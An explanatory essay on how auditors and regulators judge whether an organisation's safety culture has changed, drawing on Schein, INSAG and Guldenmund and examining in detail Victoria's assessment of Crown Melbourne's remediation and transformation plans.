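# Measuring change in safety culture: milestone-based audits and transformation plans

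## What is safety culture, and what would show that it has changed?

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other aims, such as output, cost or deadlines. The term comes from the nuclear industry, and people now also apply it to hospitals, railways and oil companies. After a serious accident or scandal, a regulator may order an organisation to change its culture and prove it has done so. The organisation usually does this through a transformation plan, a programme of several years that its board of directors approves, with objectives, dated milestones, funding and named owners. An outside reviewer checks progress and reports to the regulator. How much such a plan can prove depends on what culture is and how much of it an outsider can see.

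The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The term spread quickly, but nobody had settled its meaning or explained how to assess it. INSAG tried to do both in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4. It defined safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in organisations and the people who work for them that puts nuclear safety first and ensures that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

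INSAG uses "safety culture" to mean something good that an organisation may lack. Most organisational researchers use "culture" more neutrally, to mean something every organisation has, which may serve safety well or badly. The neutral sense suits an audit better, because an organisation must already have a culture in order to change it.

INSAG also wrote that all nuclear organisations would respond to its description of good practice by saying "But this is what we do already". It held that sound procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically, so an organisation could not prove that it already followed good practice by listing its procedures.

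### Schein's three levels

Many safety researchers take their view of culture from Edgar Schein. His *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) divides culture into three levels by how visible they are. Artefacts are what a newcomer can see and hear, such as buildings, forms, meetings, organisation charts and routine behaviour. Espoused values are the beliefs and rules that members cite when someone asks why they do things that way. Basic assumptions are the least visible level, and members take them so much for granted that anyone who questions them seems foreign or crazy.

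At a hypothetical chemical plant, two engineers must sign a form before the operators restart a unit after maintenance. The signed form is an artefact. The plant manager expresses the espoused value when she explains that two people check independently and nobody restarts the unit until both are sure. The underlying assumption may match that value. The engineers may take it for granted that the second signatory goes out to look at the valves, and that a doubt justifies losing a day of production. Or everyone may regard the second signature as a courtesy between colleagues and a refusal as an insult, in which case the plant would still have the same signed forms on file.

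Schein likewise writes that artefacts are easy to observe but hard to decipher, and that observers who guess at their meaning tend to project their own backgrounds onto them. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, for example, but the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Mayan ones were temples as well as tombs, which nobody could learn from the shape. Espoused values can mislead too. Hewlett-Packard professed teamwork and consensus under "The HP Way", while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

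Schein's account of where assumptions come from matters as much for a transformation plan as the levels do. A new rule starts as one person's opinion about what will work. If the group acts on it and it keeps working, members stop debating it and eventually forget that they ever did. In the chemical plant, an engineer would refuse to sign, the unit would stand idle for a shift, and her manager would back her, with no harm to her career. The same thing would then have to happen to somebody else. On Schein's account, a training course on the value of independent checks only offers an opinion about what will work.

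Schein (1983), in *Organizational Culture*, distinguished solutions people learn because they solve a problem from habits people learn because they prevent anxiety. A group notices when a solution stops working, but a habit of avoidance can outlast its cause because nobody willingly tests whether the danger has passed. For example, an engineer who learned that silence kept him out of trouble will not easily discover that a new manager would have welcomed his objection.

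### Climate, outputs and repairs

Safety climate is what staff say, at one moment, about how safety is treated where they work, and organisations usually measure it with a questionnaire. In *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, Guldenmund (2010) traces climate research to social psychology and its surveys, and culture research to anthropology and its long observation and interviews. Schein classes climate as an artefact, whereas Guldenmund equates it with attitudes and places it among the espoused values. Both treat it as a product of deeper assumptions.

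Culture and climate may also change at different speeds. Guldenmund cites a 1986 study that found organisational culture stable for at least five years. This is a single study of organisations in general, not of those under pressure from a regulator, so it sets no firm limit. Still, if survey answers improve during a two-year programme, a change in climate is a more likely explanation than a transformed culture.

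Plans also mix two sorts of measure. Output measures count what the organisation did, such as people trained, policies issued and meetings held. Outcome measures track what changed as a result, such as how often managers act on a warning. INSAG-4 contains both. It calls a company's statement of safety policy the primary indication of commitment at corporate level, but that statement is an output that a company can produce quickly. INSAG-4 also points to outcomes that are much harder to improve on request: the backlog of work orders, the time that safety systems spend out of service, and the strength of the corrective action after an event.

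In the chemical plant, the number of engineers who have taken the course on restarts is an output. Outcomes include how often a second signatory refuses to sign, and what happens to the restart and to the engineer afterwards. The number of refusals needs interpretation, since a year without any could mean that maintenance was careful or that people signed without checking.

A remediation plan is narrower than a transformation plan. It lists repairs to specific failings that an inquiry or regulator has found, such as redesigning a form, fitting a lock that prevents a restart without both required signatures, or clearing overdue inspections. An auditor can verify each repair by looking at it. A transformation plan is meant to change how people behave in situations that no inquiry listed. Victoria's casino regulator had to judge such a plan at Crown Melbourne. Many plans contain both kinds of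 action, and the repairs are easier to finish on time. Most of a plan's actions can therefore be complete before anyone has had to behave differently under pressure.

### Inferring what nobody can observe

Auditors cannot observe assumptions, so in practice they work from behaviour, testimony and records. INSAG argued that intangible qualities lead to tangible signs, which an assessor can use to test those underlying qualities. Two difficulties need to be addressed before asking how well surveys, interviews and incident figures perform.

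Guldenmund argues that the core of a culture is hidden from the people who share it, so asking them about it directly is no use. This casts doubt on interviews, policy documents and questionnaire answers, even when everyone is honest. People notice their own assumptions mainly when they meet a group that holds different ones, which is one reason to involve an outsider in the assessment.

The other difficulty is that the organisation knows which behaviour, testimony and records the auditor will inspect. A plant that expects an auditor to sample its restart forms will make sure that the forms are in order. Nobody need intend to deceive. Managers put effort into what is scrutinised, so the audit results improve faster than the safety culture they are supposed to measure.

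Guldenmund's research method offers a partial answer. The researcher collects artefacts and stated values, proposes the assumption that would explain them, and works out a situation in which that assumption would have to be visible. The researcher then observes that situation, revises the proposal, and repeats the cycle until new material adds nothing. Suppose an auditor suspects that the second signature in the chemical plant is a courtesy. If the suspicion is right, the second signature should follow the first within a minute or so on busy nights, and the gate log should show that the second engineer never entered the unit. This tests the suspicion because the records could also contradict it. The test works best the first time, because after the plant learns that auditors compare signatures with gate logs, engineers will walk through the gate, and the auditor must find out whether they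 look at the valves.

### What a claim of change needs

We can check a claim that safety culture has changed only if we have a baseline, a difference from that baseline, a reason to credit the programme with the difference, and evidence that the difference has lasted.

The baseline is the value of a measure before the programme began. *Safety culture*, guidance for engineers on improving culture from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, also starts from an initial assessment. In a regulatory case, a survey taken after an inquiry has reported describes an organisation in shock, because staff have read the headlines and some executives may have left. Old records, such as restart forms and gate logs from the previous decade, can help because nobody wrote them with this audit in mind.

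A baseline also has to come from a group that shares a culture, because a company-wide score may not describe any group within the company. Guldenmund describes research on US Navy crews in which sailors in the same division, such as navigation or maintenance, gave answers similar enough to combine, but averages for a whole department or ship did not appear justified.

To show that safety culture has changed, a difference between measurements has to be larger than the ordinary variation from year to year, and the measurements have to use the same method. The auditor and the plant should also agree which direction counts as progress before the figures arrive, because almost any figure can be interpreted flatteringly afterwards. For example, a rise in refusals to sign from two a year to fifteen is probably progress, at least for a while, in a plant where engineers used to sign as a courtesy.

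Showing that the programme caused the improvement is harder. The accident and the regulator's presence both frighten people into taking more care, and a fall in orders might also help by easing the pressure on production. Chance also plays a part. If a plant averages four serious events a year and the regulator steps in after a year with nine, the next year will probably be better whatever the plant does. An auditor can partly separate these effects from the programme's by comparing sites that started it at different times, or by checking whether only the places where it was active improved. Few organisations are large enough for these comparisons to be conclusive. A more modest test is to trace particular decisions and ask those who made them what influenced their choice.

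Persistence means that the new behaviour continues after the special funding and supervision have ended. It matters because, in Schein's account, only repeated success turns a value into an assumption, and repetition takes time. Schein argued in his 1983 paper that what a group teaches newcomers is a test of whether its members share a solution. An auditor could apply this test by asking an engineer who joined the plant last month what the second signature is for and who explained it.

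### Can anyone measure a culture?

Some scholars reject the idea of safety culture. In *How safety culture can make us think*, Le Coze (2019) places them at one end of a range of views in the recent literature. At the other end are supporters of maturity models, which rank organisations from poor to excellent. Between them, Le Coze places researchers who study the idea with detachment and others who accept it under certain conditions.

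Researchers who favour measuring safety culture treat it as something an organisation has, like a structure or a budget. They assume that a limited number of dimensions can describe it, so managers can survey those dimensions, intervene and survey again. The IAEA partly takes this approach. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* describes a model that organisations can use to set goals, make changes and measure progress. The practical argument for measurement is strong, because accident investigators keep naming culture as a cause and a board that answers for its organisation's culture needs some way to assess it.

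Interpretive scholars reply that an organisation *is* a culture. In their view, its members continually remake the meaning of what they do, and an outsider can interpret that meaning but cannot measure it on a scale. Guldenmund, who has sympathy for both camps, leaves open whether two researchers studying the same company would find the same underlying assumptions there. He also notes that anthropologists try not to grade the cultures they study, whereas anyone concerned with safety has to.

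The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2018) writes that the terms "culture" and "safety culture" are "widely misunderstood and misused". In a seminar for Safe Work Australia, a government agency, he recommended understanding culture as "the ways we do things around here", which makes it a matter of group practice. In *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, he tells oil and gas companies to give up campaigns for the hearts and minds of front-line workers. He says they should instead identify and remove the obvious precursors of catastrophe, in an effort led from the top.

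Since 2002, Norway's petroleum regulations have required companies to encourage a "sound health, safety and environment culture", and the regulator left each company to decide what that meant. Critics asked how anyone could audit such a culture or punish a company for lacking it. *Regulating the Intangible. Searching for Safety Culture in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry*, a study based on interviews with eight people from the regulator and thirteen from the industry, quotes one view from the literature that regulators should "stay away from safety culture and stick to rules instead".

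The early results supported the critics. The regulator had wanted companies to pay attention to management and systems, but companies bought surveys from consultants, had workers sign individual safety contracts, and handed out T-shirts saying the wearer was responsible for safety. The regulator eventually reworded the rule to remove its emphasis on "everyone" taking responsibility. Yet interviewees on both sides thought the rule had done some good. Inspectors began to ask top managers what information they had on how safety was really going, and found that managers fell back on monthly accident statistics.

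The study is fairly weak evidence of benefit, because the interviewees were looking back over years, none of them worked on the front line, and accidents were not measured. Some company interviewees said they would have run their culture programmes anyway, which raises the attribution problem again. The regulator's policy of not issuing orders on the basis of the culture rule is more telling. It used culture to start conversations and used its legal powers for other matters. A transformation plan that ends with a regulator's verdict attaches consequences to a judgement about culture, which the Norwegian regulator chose to avoid.

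Other researchers think regulators can do more. *How can regulatory authorities improve safety in organizations by influencing safety culture?* (Nævestad, Storesund Hesjevoll and Elvik, 2021) reviews several high-risk fields and identifies six relationships between regulators and safety culture. But it is easier for a regulator to influence a culture than to certify that it has changed.

The two camps are closer in practice than they sound, since both would send an auditor to watch what engineers do when a restart is late and a valve looks doubtful. A record of such practices is enough for many purposes, but not when the regulator has to decide whether to end its supervision. Practices observed under supervision do not show what people will do without it, and predicting that requires some view of what the engineers have come to take for granted.

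## How did Victoria's casino regulator test whether Crown Melbourne had changed?

Crown Melbourne runs Victoria's only casino. In February 2021 the state government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, to examine whether the company was fit to keep its licence. Ray Finkelstein, who led the inquiry, reported in October that Crown's conduct had been "illegal, dishonest, unethical and exploitative". Staff had encouraged customers to gamble beyond their means, criminals had laundered money at the casino, and the company had underpaid its casino tax and misled its regulators. Victoria then created a new regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC). According to the VGCCC's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024), Finkelstein blamed directors who did not make the company meet its obligations, executives who were indifferent to their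 own obligations, lawyers who failed to advise against misconduct, and the influence of the parent company's former executive chairman.

Crown's case differs from industrial safety in that Crown made money from its misconduct for years, whereas a disaster at a chemical plant is rare and nobody wants it. Casinos also produce far more evidence. Gamblers' cards record how long they play, cashiers log transactions and cameras cover the floor, so a regulator can count harmful events, while a plant inspector might wait decades to see one. The cases are similar in that managers let revenue override the protection of other people, and employees did not feel able to object. The VGCCC also had to decide by a fixed date whether Crown would go on behaving better once supervision eased, a problem familiar to any safety regulator.

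### Two years to reform

Finkelstein recommended letting Crown operate for two more years under close supervision instead of cancelling its licence at once. He thought cancellation would hurt employees, suppliers and the state's economy, and that Crown's existing reform programme would probably succeed. He also wrote that embedding cultural change can take three to five years, an estimate that appears in the VGCCC's public account of the licence decision, *Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2024). By that estimate, the two-year deadline fell at least a year before anyone could expect a changed culture.

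Under the law Parliament passed, Crown would automatically lose its licence unless the VGCCC was "clearly satisfied" by 14 April 2024 that Crown was suitable and that keeping the licence in force was in the public interest.

That threat would have meant little if Victoria could not carry it out. Early in 2022 the regulator realised that Crown had never had to prepare for a handover, so removing the company might have endangered thousands of jobs. Through a project known as "Plan B", it worked with the government to strengthen the law on statutory managers, got Crown and its new owner, Blackstone, to agree to keep supplying services after a cancellation, and put an adviser on standby to run the casino. The VGCCC wrote that it never wanted to face an operator that was "too big to fail". Its eventual decision in Crown's favour is more credible because it had made refusal a practical option.

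Stephen O'Bryan KC became Special Manager on 1 January 2022, the day the VGCCC began work. He was an independent reviewer who had access to every part of the casino's operations and could give Crown binding directions, but he had no vote on the licence. His four reports to the minister and the VGCCC ran to nearly 4,000 pages. The Royal Commission had drafted his instructions in an appendix to its report, and the Special Manager (2024) reproduced them with his first interim report. He had to look for maladministration and illegal or improper conduct, state whether directors and executives had cooperated with him, and evaluate matters such as Crown's analysis of the root causes of its failures.

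In his final report, the Special Manager (2023) stressed that Crown had designed its own reforms and that his job, unlike that of monitors in some other jurisdictions, was to assess them. He therefore did not have to assess his own work.

### All 342 deliverables complete

Crown drew up a remediation plan in March 2022, after O'Bryan directed it to. The final version had 117 activities, and Crown split most of them into three deliverables each: design the change, implement it and embed it. That made 342 deliverables. For each one Crown assembled a "closure package", a file of evidence that the work was complete, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young validated every package.

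A year into the plan, Crown reordered the work and improved the closure criteria. It also added actions from a root cause analysis by Ernst & Young, so Ernst & Young was validating some work that its own analysis had prompted. A firm with no earlier role in the programme would have provided a stronger check, though this overlap does not make the validation wrong.

Special Manager O'Bryan reported that Crown had completed all 342 deliverables by December 2023, including every one labelled "embed", but he concluded that change was not yet embedded across its workforce. Crown could complete deliverables without changing what staff believed. For example, it could approve a new code of conduct, train people in it and build it into appraisals while a dealer still thought it pointless to raise a concern. Anyone who saw only the completion rate would have greatly overestimated Crown's progress. O'Bryan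 had warned in earlier reports that the remediation plan was unlikely to be enough by itself, because Crown also had to sustain the changes.

### The six-part framework

O'Bryan had to assess the culture before it had finished changing, so he set out a six-part framework for what should be visible after two years in an organisation on course to change.

He expected four of them to be clearly observable by December 2023:

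- **Aligned objectives:** Crown's activities and strategies had to fit together, and profit could no longer take precedence over preventing harm.
- **Methods to assess progress:** Crown had to state its criteria for success and have an effective way of testing itself against them.
- **Governance:** the board and its committees had to promote discipline, self-assessment and continuous improvement.
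- **Leadership:** leaders at all levels had to drive the change through their words, decisions and behaviour.

The other two parts were systemic reinforcement (the training, policies and rewards that keep new behaviour going) and embedded change (evidence that employees had begun to think and act differently). O'Bryan used these to judge how much progress Crown had made and whether the change was likely to last.

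The framework therefore partly assesses conditions that make cultural change more likely, such as clear objectives and a diligent board. O'Bryan, the Special Manager, cited research on the importance of leadership, but a company could meet all of these conditions and still not change. Only the part on embedded change deals directly with whether people behave differently, and he did not expect Crown to have embedded its changes yet.

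His evidence was unusually direct. He and his staff attended board and committee meetings, read the papers and minutes, reanalysed three years of employee surveys, and spoke with small groups of customer-facing employees and middle managers. He concluded that Crown had the "critical foundations" for change and a "realistic prospect" of achieving it. He saw a "new way of doing things" in the teams responsible for financial crime and gambling harm, which had been at the centre of the reforms.

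The detailed findings are more mixed than that conclusion. The board had a majority of independent directors, questioned management closely and sent weak reports back. Yet on at least two occasions management gave the board incomplete or incorrect information about whether Crown was complying with the new governance rules. This is a small number over a busy period, but the board needs accurate information from management to supervise the reforms.

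Middle managers were a bigger problem. The Royal Commission had noted talk of "permafrost", or resistance to change, among them. Crown still had no reliable definition of who they were, so O'Bryan's office did its own count. In the 2023 survey, 73 per cent of respondents said that their manager behaved in accordance with Crown's values, but the figure ranged from 58 to 88 per cent across the gaming teams. As with the US Navy crews that Guldenmund describes, an average for the whole organisation is a poor guide to any one group in it. Crown had introduced a performance management system and variable pay to reward better conduct, but these applied only to salaried staff, and only 11 per cent of middle managers were salaried. According to Schein, employees learn what an organisation really values from what happens after they act, and at Crown these managers mostly decided what happened.

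Training was another form of reinforcement, and in 2023, for the first time, Crown made bonuses depend on completing it. But internal audits and O'Bryan's own tests found errors in the completion records, because staff entered attendance at face-to-face sessions by hand. Even the number of people trained was therefore less reliable than it appeared. A coding error in the rules for assigning courses had also led to a serious breach of the anti-money-laundering programme.

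### Measures that could not show failure

The Special Manager, Stephen O'Bryan, directed Crown in April 2023 to assess its own progress, partly to see whether it could criticise itself. The first draft, in May, mostly described completed activities and gave little evidence that they had worked. Management revised the draft in September, and the board asked for more changes before approving the final text in October. O'Bryan thought the final version was more balanced, but Crown still had not defined what would count as "adequate" or "effective", or clearly stated whether it was complying with the law.

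He had made a similar complaint in June 2023, when many of the figures managers used to track the reforms counted activity rather than outcomes. He said the move to outcome measures was slow partly because they were hard to define for something like culture, and partly because there was little good baseline data. Crown later completed a baseline study of gambling harm. Unless that study drew on older records, it would help to track progress from 2023 onwards but could not show how much had changed since the Royal Commission.

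Crown was also drafting a scorecard for the transformation. Many of its measures were composites, such as a "PlaySafe score", named after Crown's programme for reducing gambling harm. O'Bryan objected that a composite can hide what drives it. For example, if a score averaged the share of staff trained and the share of at-risk gamblers whom staff approached, a ten-point rise in training would cancel out a ten-point fall in approaches. The score would not move, although the casino would have become more dangerous. Worse, 12 of the 15 measures had no target, so no result on them could count as a failure.

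O'Bryan nevertheless found that Crown had "some of the key elements" it needed to measure its progress. This was generous, given that he expected the foundation to be clearly observable by then.

In the survey, 55 per cent of respondents agreed that employees can express their views without fear of negative consequences, and 45 per cent answered unfavourably. (These figures add up to 100 per cent, so either the survey did not offer a neutral answer or the analysts counted neutral answers as unfavourable.) The Special Manager compared this with data from the consultancy Mercer, covering about 71,000 people at 86 Australian companies, where 69 per cent agreed. Crown's figures for speaking up had improved between 2021 and 2022 but appeared to have levelled off since.

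Other answers were much better. The share who thought that Crown prioritised compliance rose from 77 per cent in 2021 to 85 per cent in 2023, and more than 90 per cent agreed every year that compliance was everyone's responsibility. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who understood how to make a whistleblower report rose from 63 to 74 per cent, but the share confident that Crown would address one rose only from 57 to 61 per cent. Crown had evidently told people what it now stood for and how to complain, but had been less successful in persuading them that complaining was safe or useful. In the discussions, one customer-facing employee described being "just one of thousands", and others said they had raised concerns and nothing had happened.

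Some employees also worried about the confidentiality of the surveys, so the figure of 45 per cent may understate the problem. In Crown's defence, the Special Manager cited a five-year British study of 47 financial firms that rarely found significant improvement in speaking up, and he described Crown's position as what one might expect at that stage. The comparison is a fair way to judge Crown's pace, but it does not lessen any dealer's fear of reporting a problem.

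### "Clearly satisfied"

The Royal Commission's appendix required O'Bryan to evaluate both the implementation and the effectiveness of Crown's culture programme. He found that Crown had implemented it well so far, but wrote that it was too early to tell whether it was effective because many initiatives were only in their first year. He instead assessed whether the programme had the potential to work, based on its design, which matched a roadmap by the consultancy Deloitte, and its delivery to date. He still concluded that Crown had satisfactorily addressed the appendix's requirements on culture.

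On 13 March 2024 the VGCCC said it was "clearly satisfied" that Crown was suitable. The legislation does not define "clearly satisfied", which the VGCCC took to require "a state of actual persuasion". It called suitability a value judgement and said a suitable operator must at least obey the law, act honestly, deter illegal and immoral behaviour, not exploit gamblers, actively minimise harm and cooperate candidly with regulators.

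The regulator based its decision less on culture than on new constraints and Crown's recent conduct. Crown now had a majority-independent board, as its licence required, and the former executive chairman no longer had any interest in the company. Since December 2023 the law had required anyone playing the gaming machines to use a card and set limits in advance. Crown had banned junkets, the organised trips for high-spending gamblers that had exposed the casino to organised crime. It had also paid A$250 million in fines from the VGCCC, and a court had imposed a further A$450 million on Crown's Melbourne and Perth casinos for failures to prevent money laundering. O'Bryan had found no evidence of the kind of misconduct Finkelstein had uncovered.

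The regulator had also watched Crown defend itself in disciplinary cases. It wrote that Crown's responses just after the Royal Commission were not those of a suitable company, but that its later submissions were appropriate and supported by evidence. This is better evidence of change than a closure package, because Crown stood to lose money in those cases and could have gained from obstruction. The evidence is limited, though, because Crown also risked losing its licence and so had a strong reason to cooperate whatever its managers believed.

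The VGCCC found Crown suitable even though O'Bryan thought it too early to judge the culture programme, reasoning that "transformation is a much higher test than suitability". A company can be fit to hold a licence while it is still reforming, and the VGCCC counted Crown's recognition that its work was unfinished in Crown's favour. The law also allowed the VGCCC only to keep Crown or remove it, and removing a company that had done nearly everything the inquiry asked would have been hard to justify.

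There is a good case against the decision as a finding about culture, mostly based on the regulator's own documents. The VGCCC wrote that Crown had "comprehensively addressed" the failures of governance, culture and risk management, and cited changes to the board, the risk framework, policies and training. It did not report the culture programme's results or mention the 45 per cent. It also wrote that there was "no evidence" that Crown's culture still put profit ahead of good governance, and that O'Bryan's reports showed that Crown had rebalanced the two. But Parliament had asked the regulator to be positively satisfied. Two quiet years are also weak evidence about what happens afterwards, because Crown spent them under what the regulator itself described as probably the closest scrutiny of any casino in the world.

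The VGCCC also argued that the momentum of the reforms would make them hard for Crown to abandon. Yet in its public account it endorsed O'Bryan's list of risks, the first of which was "flagging momentum and management commitment".

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Crown. O'Bryan wrote that government reforms and pressure from the regulator had driven the major changes to gambling protection and their pace, and that Crown had been slower to act on this than on money laundering. A gaming machine that will not run without a card protects gamblers whether or not the manager on duty cares about them. This helps the regulator, which need not wait for attitudes to change, but it means that better results on gambling harm are not by themselves evidence of a better culture.

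The decision makes most sense as a choice to let a heavily constrained company keep operating while the regulator monitored it. It does not establish that Crown's culture had changed, and the regulator's next step suggests that it knew this. Outsiders could not assess the evidence at the time because the VGCCC (2024) did not publish O'Bryan's final report until 26 April, six weeks after the decision.

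### A plan with the force of law

Crown's board had approved the Melbourne Transformation Plan just before O'Bryan's final report. The plan covers three years, to 31 December 2026, and began with 23 programmes of work. It has more than 100 actions, according to the Premier of Victoria's *New Laws To Increase Scrutiny Of Crown Melbourne*. O'Bryan had pressed for such a plan and found it had suitable milestones and "at least some measurable outcomes". Crown had committed money only for the 2023–24 financial year and left later funding to its annual budgets.

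The regulator, the VGCCC, made the plan binding on 19 April 2024 through its *Direction to Implement and Report on Melbourne Transformation Plan* (2024), known as MTP-1. Clause 1 orders Crown to implement the plan. The obligations last until the regulator confirms in writing that it is satisfied that Crown has completed every programme.

Clauses 2 and 3 gave Crown a month to propose a reporting framework for the regulator's approval. For each programme, Crown had to choose a suitably qualified senior manager to lead the work and attest to the steps taken. The chief executive and the board must attest to the accuracy of each status report. Crown sends the regulator these reports at least every three months and a public version at least every six. Between reports, it must give timely notice of any failure to keep to the plan. The attestations make it hard for a director to claim later that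 nobody told the board, though they do not prove that a report is true.

Crown's status reports must address several of O'Bryan's concerns. Crown must supply information on the scorecard, state what it budgeted and spent on each programme, and explain why that was enough. It must also justify the number of advisers on the gaming floor at busy times, which O'Bryan had found too low. For each programme, Crown must explain how its steps helped to reduce gambling harm and to reinforce a culture of acting "lawfully, ethically and responsibly". This last requirement is about outcomes, but the regulator set no measure or target for it, so Crown can meet it with a written explanation alone.

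The requirement to hand over internal papers is stronger. Crown must give the regulator all the documents of the committee that steers the transformation, including every internal and external audit result it receives and the reviews that follow each completed programme. Managers need these papers to run the work, so they are harder to polish than a report written for a regulator. But people may write more guardedly once they know the regulator will read the papers, and the direction does not require Crown to publish them.

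Clauses 4 and 5 require Crown to update the plan at least every six months and to explain each change, with the board papers behind it. Crown must show that the changes suit the circumstances and do not compromise the plan's "strategic intent or key deliverables". If a three-year plan were never revised, people would soon be finishing work that no longer mattered, but a company that can rewrite its own plan can also drop whatever is going badly. The board papers help the regulator tell whether a change was made because circumstances changed or because the work was going badly.

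Clauses 6 and 7 require an annual "independence attestation", approved by the board. In it Crown declares that over the past year:

- it kept its autonomy over the plan and the casino's operations;
- its parent company, Crown Resorts, and its owner did not try to control those decisions;
- nobody at Crown Melbourne let the interests of the parent or owner take precedence;
- the parent and owner did nothing that could compromise the plan or Crown Melbourne's compliance with its obligations; and
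- they gave enough money, services and other support to carry out the plan.

Crown must tell the regulator within 28 days if something happens that would prevent the board from making this declaration. The clause addresses a known cause of Crown's failures, since Finkelstein had found that outside influence on the company contributed to them. It also covers a less visible way to end a reform, which is to keep the plan but underfund it.

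The maximum penalty for disobeying was 50 penalty units, the units in which Victorian law sets fines. This was far less than the A$100 million that the regulator could impose in a disciplinary case. The state government announced that it would legislate for higher penalties. The next review of Crown's licence was probably a more serious consequence for the company.

### What has happened since

O'Bryan's term ended on 30 June 2024. Ian Silk, who had chaired Crown Melbourne through much of the reform, left the role in 2025. Australasian Leisure Management's *Former Victorian Sport and Tourism Minister Martin Pakula named Chair* (2025) reported his successor's appointment that April. O'Bryan had named dependence on key people as a risk to the reforms, so the change of chair is a small test of whether the reforms will last after the people who led them leave.

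Crown has issued four public status reports. In the third, for July to December 2025, Crown Melbourne reported mostly outputs: 180,967 conversations between staff and guests about safer gambling during the year, more than 21 million transactions monitored, and 8,192 hours of training in harm prevention. For some of these, it is unclear whether a higher number is better. More conversations, for example, could mean that staff are more alert or that more customers are in trouble.

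The best outcome measure is the share of guests with a card who gambled for three and a half hours or more without an adequate break. It fell from an average of 2.54 per cent in 2024 to 1.94 per cent in 2025. Long sessions were among the failings that Finkelstein identified, and the figure is comparable between years. But Crown divides by all its carded gamblers, including those who stay for half an hour, so the rate among people at real risk could be much higher. Part of the fall may also be due to rules and technology, since the VGCCC's *Crown Casino* page lists mandatory breaks after three and six hours among the protections that the government and regulator have been introducing.

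Crown also reported that it had closed 67 per cent of whistleblower reports within 90 days. This figure measures speed, not whether the reports were right, whether anyone acted on them, or how the people who made them fared afterwards. According to the third report, Crown listened to more than 2,300 employees about its culture, but the report gives no figure for fear of speaking up. In its update for January to June 2026, Crown Melbourne (2026) announced that it had completed its annual survey again. In the accompanying message, the chief executive called the results "valuable insights" but did not give them. Neither document shows whether the 45 per cent has changed.

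In its *Reasons for Decision* (2025), dated 19 August 2025, the VGCCC found that Crown had contravened two of the casino regulations introduced in 2023, and the regulator issued Crown a letter of censure. The letter was a mild penalty compared with the fines of 2022 and 2023. One censure is not evidence that the reforms have failed, and O'Bryan had expected some breaches to continue in such a heavily regulated business.

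The regulator has also audited how Crown is carrying out the plan. It supplemented MTP-1 in April 2025 and again on 1 April 2026. The second supplement, the VGCCC's *Supplementary Section 23 Direction Regarding the Melbourne Transformation Plan* (2026), gave Crown until 31 December 2026 to complete the actions required by those audits. The direction does not list these actions. By 28 January 2027, Crown must submit a final report in which the board attests, after making proper enquiries, whether everything is complete. If work remains, the board must name each unfinished item, explain the delay and give a new date. Allowing the board to report unfinished work is sensible because it reduces the pressure to call incomplete work finished.

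The plan stays in force until the VGCCC issues a completion notice, which will confirm only that Crown has done what it promised. The harder question of whether the culture has changed will come up in the regulator's next full review of Crown's suitability, due in 2027. The VGCCC expects progress on the plan to be central to that review. By then the culture programme will have run for about five years, the top of Finkelstein's range, so it will no longer be too early to judge. If Crown still asks employees whether they agree with the same statement about speaking without fear, the regulator can compare their answers with those from 2023, when 55 per cent agreed.

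## What makes a milestone a test of culture and not a finished task?

A milestone tests culture only if an organisation can do all the planned work and still miss it. Crown's design, implement and embed stages did not meet that standard. Many plans contain milestones such as "deliver speak-up training by June", which a company can meet by hiring a trainer and having staff attend.

Suppose the 300 workers at the chemical plant from the earlier example also rarely report near misses, and filed only 24 reports last year. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The *Process Safety Beacon*, a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, advises workers to report one whenever they cannot keep a process within its safe limits or a safety device activates. Tony Gower-Jones, a veteran of safety management in oil, gas and rail, told New Energy World that an organisation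 of 3,000 people might receive 2,000 to 10,000 reports a year. At that rate the plant would receive 200 to 1,000, far more than 24, though this is one practitioner's rough estimate.

### From root cause to consequence

A plan that could show whether the plant has changed needs nine connected parts.

| Link | At the plant | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Most reports get no answer, and two workers lost overtime after their reports delayed a shipment | The plan treats the wrong problem |
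| Board objective | Workers report hazards and managers deal with them, even when this delays production | The safety department takes on the problem but cannot overrule the production manager |
| Behaviour that must change | Supervisors accept reports without penalty, and managers reply and arrange repairs | Nobody knows what to look for |
| Outcome measure, baseline and target | Managers acted on 6 of 24 reports last year; the target is 80 per cent | Almost any later figure can pass for progress |
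| Milestone and closure criteria | By a set date, six months of records and an inspection must show the new behaviour | The people doing the work decide afterwards what counts as finished |
| Owner | The production manager | Each manager waits for another to act |
| Funding | The maintenance budget covers the extra repairs | Reports pile up and workers conclude that reporting is pointless |
| Independent check | An outside reviewer inspects repairs and talks to the workers who reported the faults | The production manager assesses himself |
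| Consequence of failure | The regulator withholds approval for a new unit | A missed date turns into a later date |

The root cause matters most because everything else depends on it. Speak-up training is meant for workers who do not know how to report or lack the confidence. Workers at this plant know how, but they have learned from experience not to bother. Training could make matters worse, because more people would report a fault and hear nothing back. The managers could have found this out by reading the 24 old reports and asking what happened to the people who filed them.

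The diagnosis also means that supervisors and managers have to change first, even though the workers are the ones who keep quiet. The budget has to cover the repairs that follow from the training as well as the training itself. Repairing 200 faults a year at £2,000 each, for example, would cost £400,000 a year.

A near-miss programme can fail at several points between the event and the repair. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) divides the process into seven stages so that a site can look for where its own programme is weak. The division is based on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical facilities.

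### Where company reports stop

Published accounts of culture programmes usually leave out what the activities led to. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which is responsible for the UK Corporate Governance Code, reviews a sample of 100 companies' reports each year. Its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) found that most companies mentioned embedding their culture, but many did so in generic terms, and some repeated the Code's wording. The majority did not explain what their directors were doing to promote the culture. Seventy-five companies reported face-to-face meetings between directors and the workforce, but only 25 gave any detail of what was discussed or what employees said, and fewer still gave meaningful detail of what followed.

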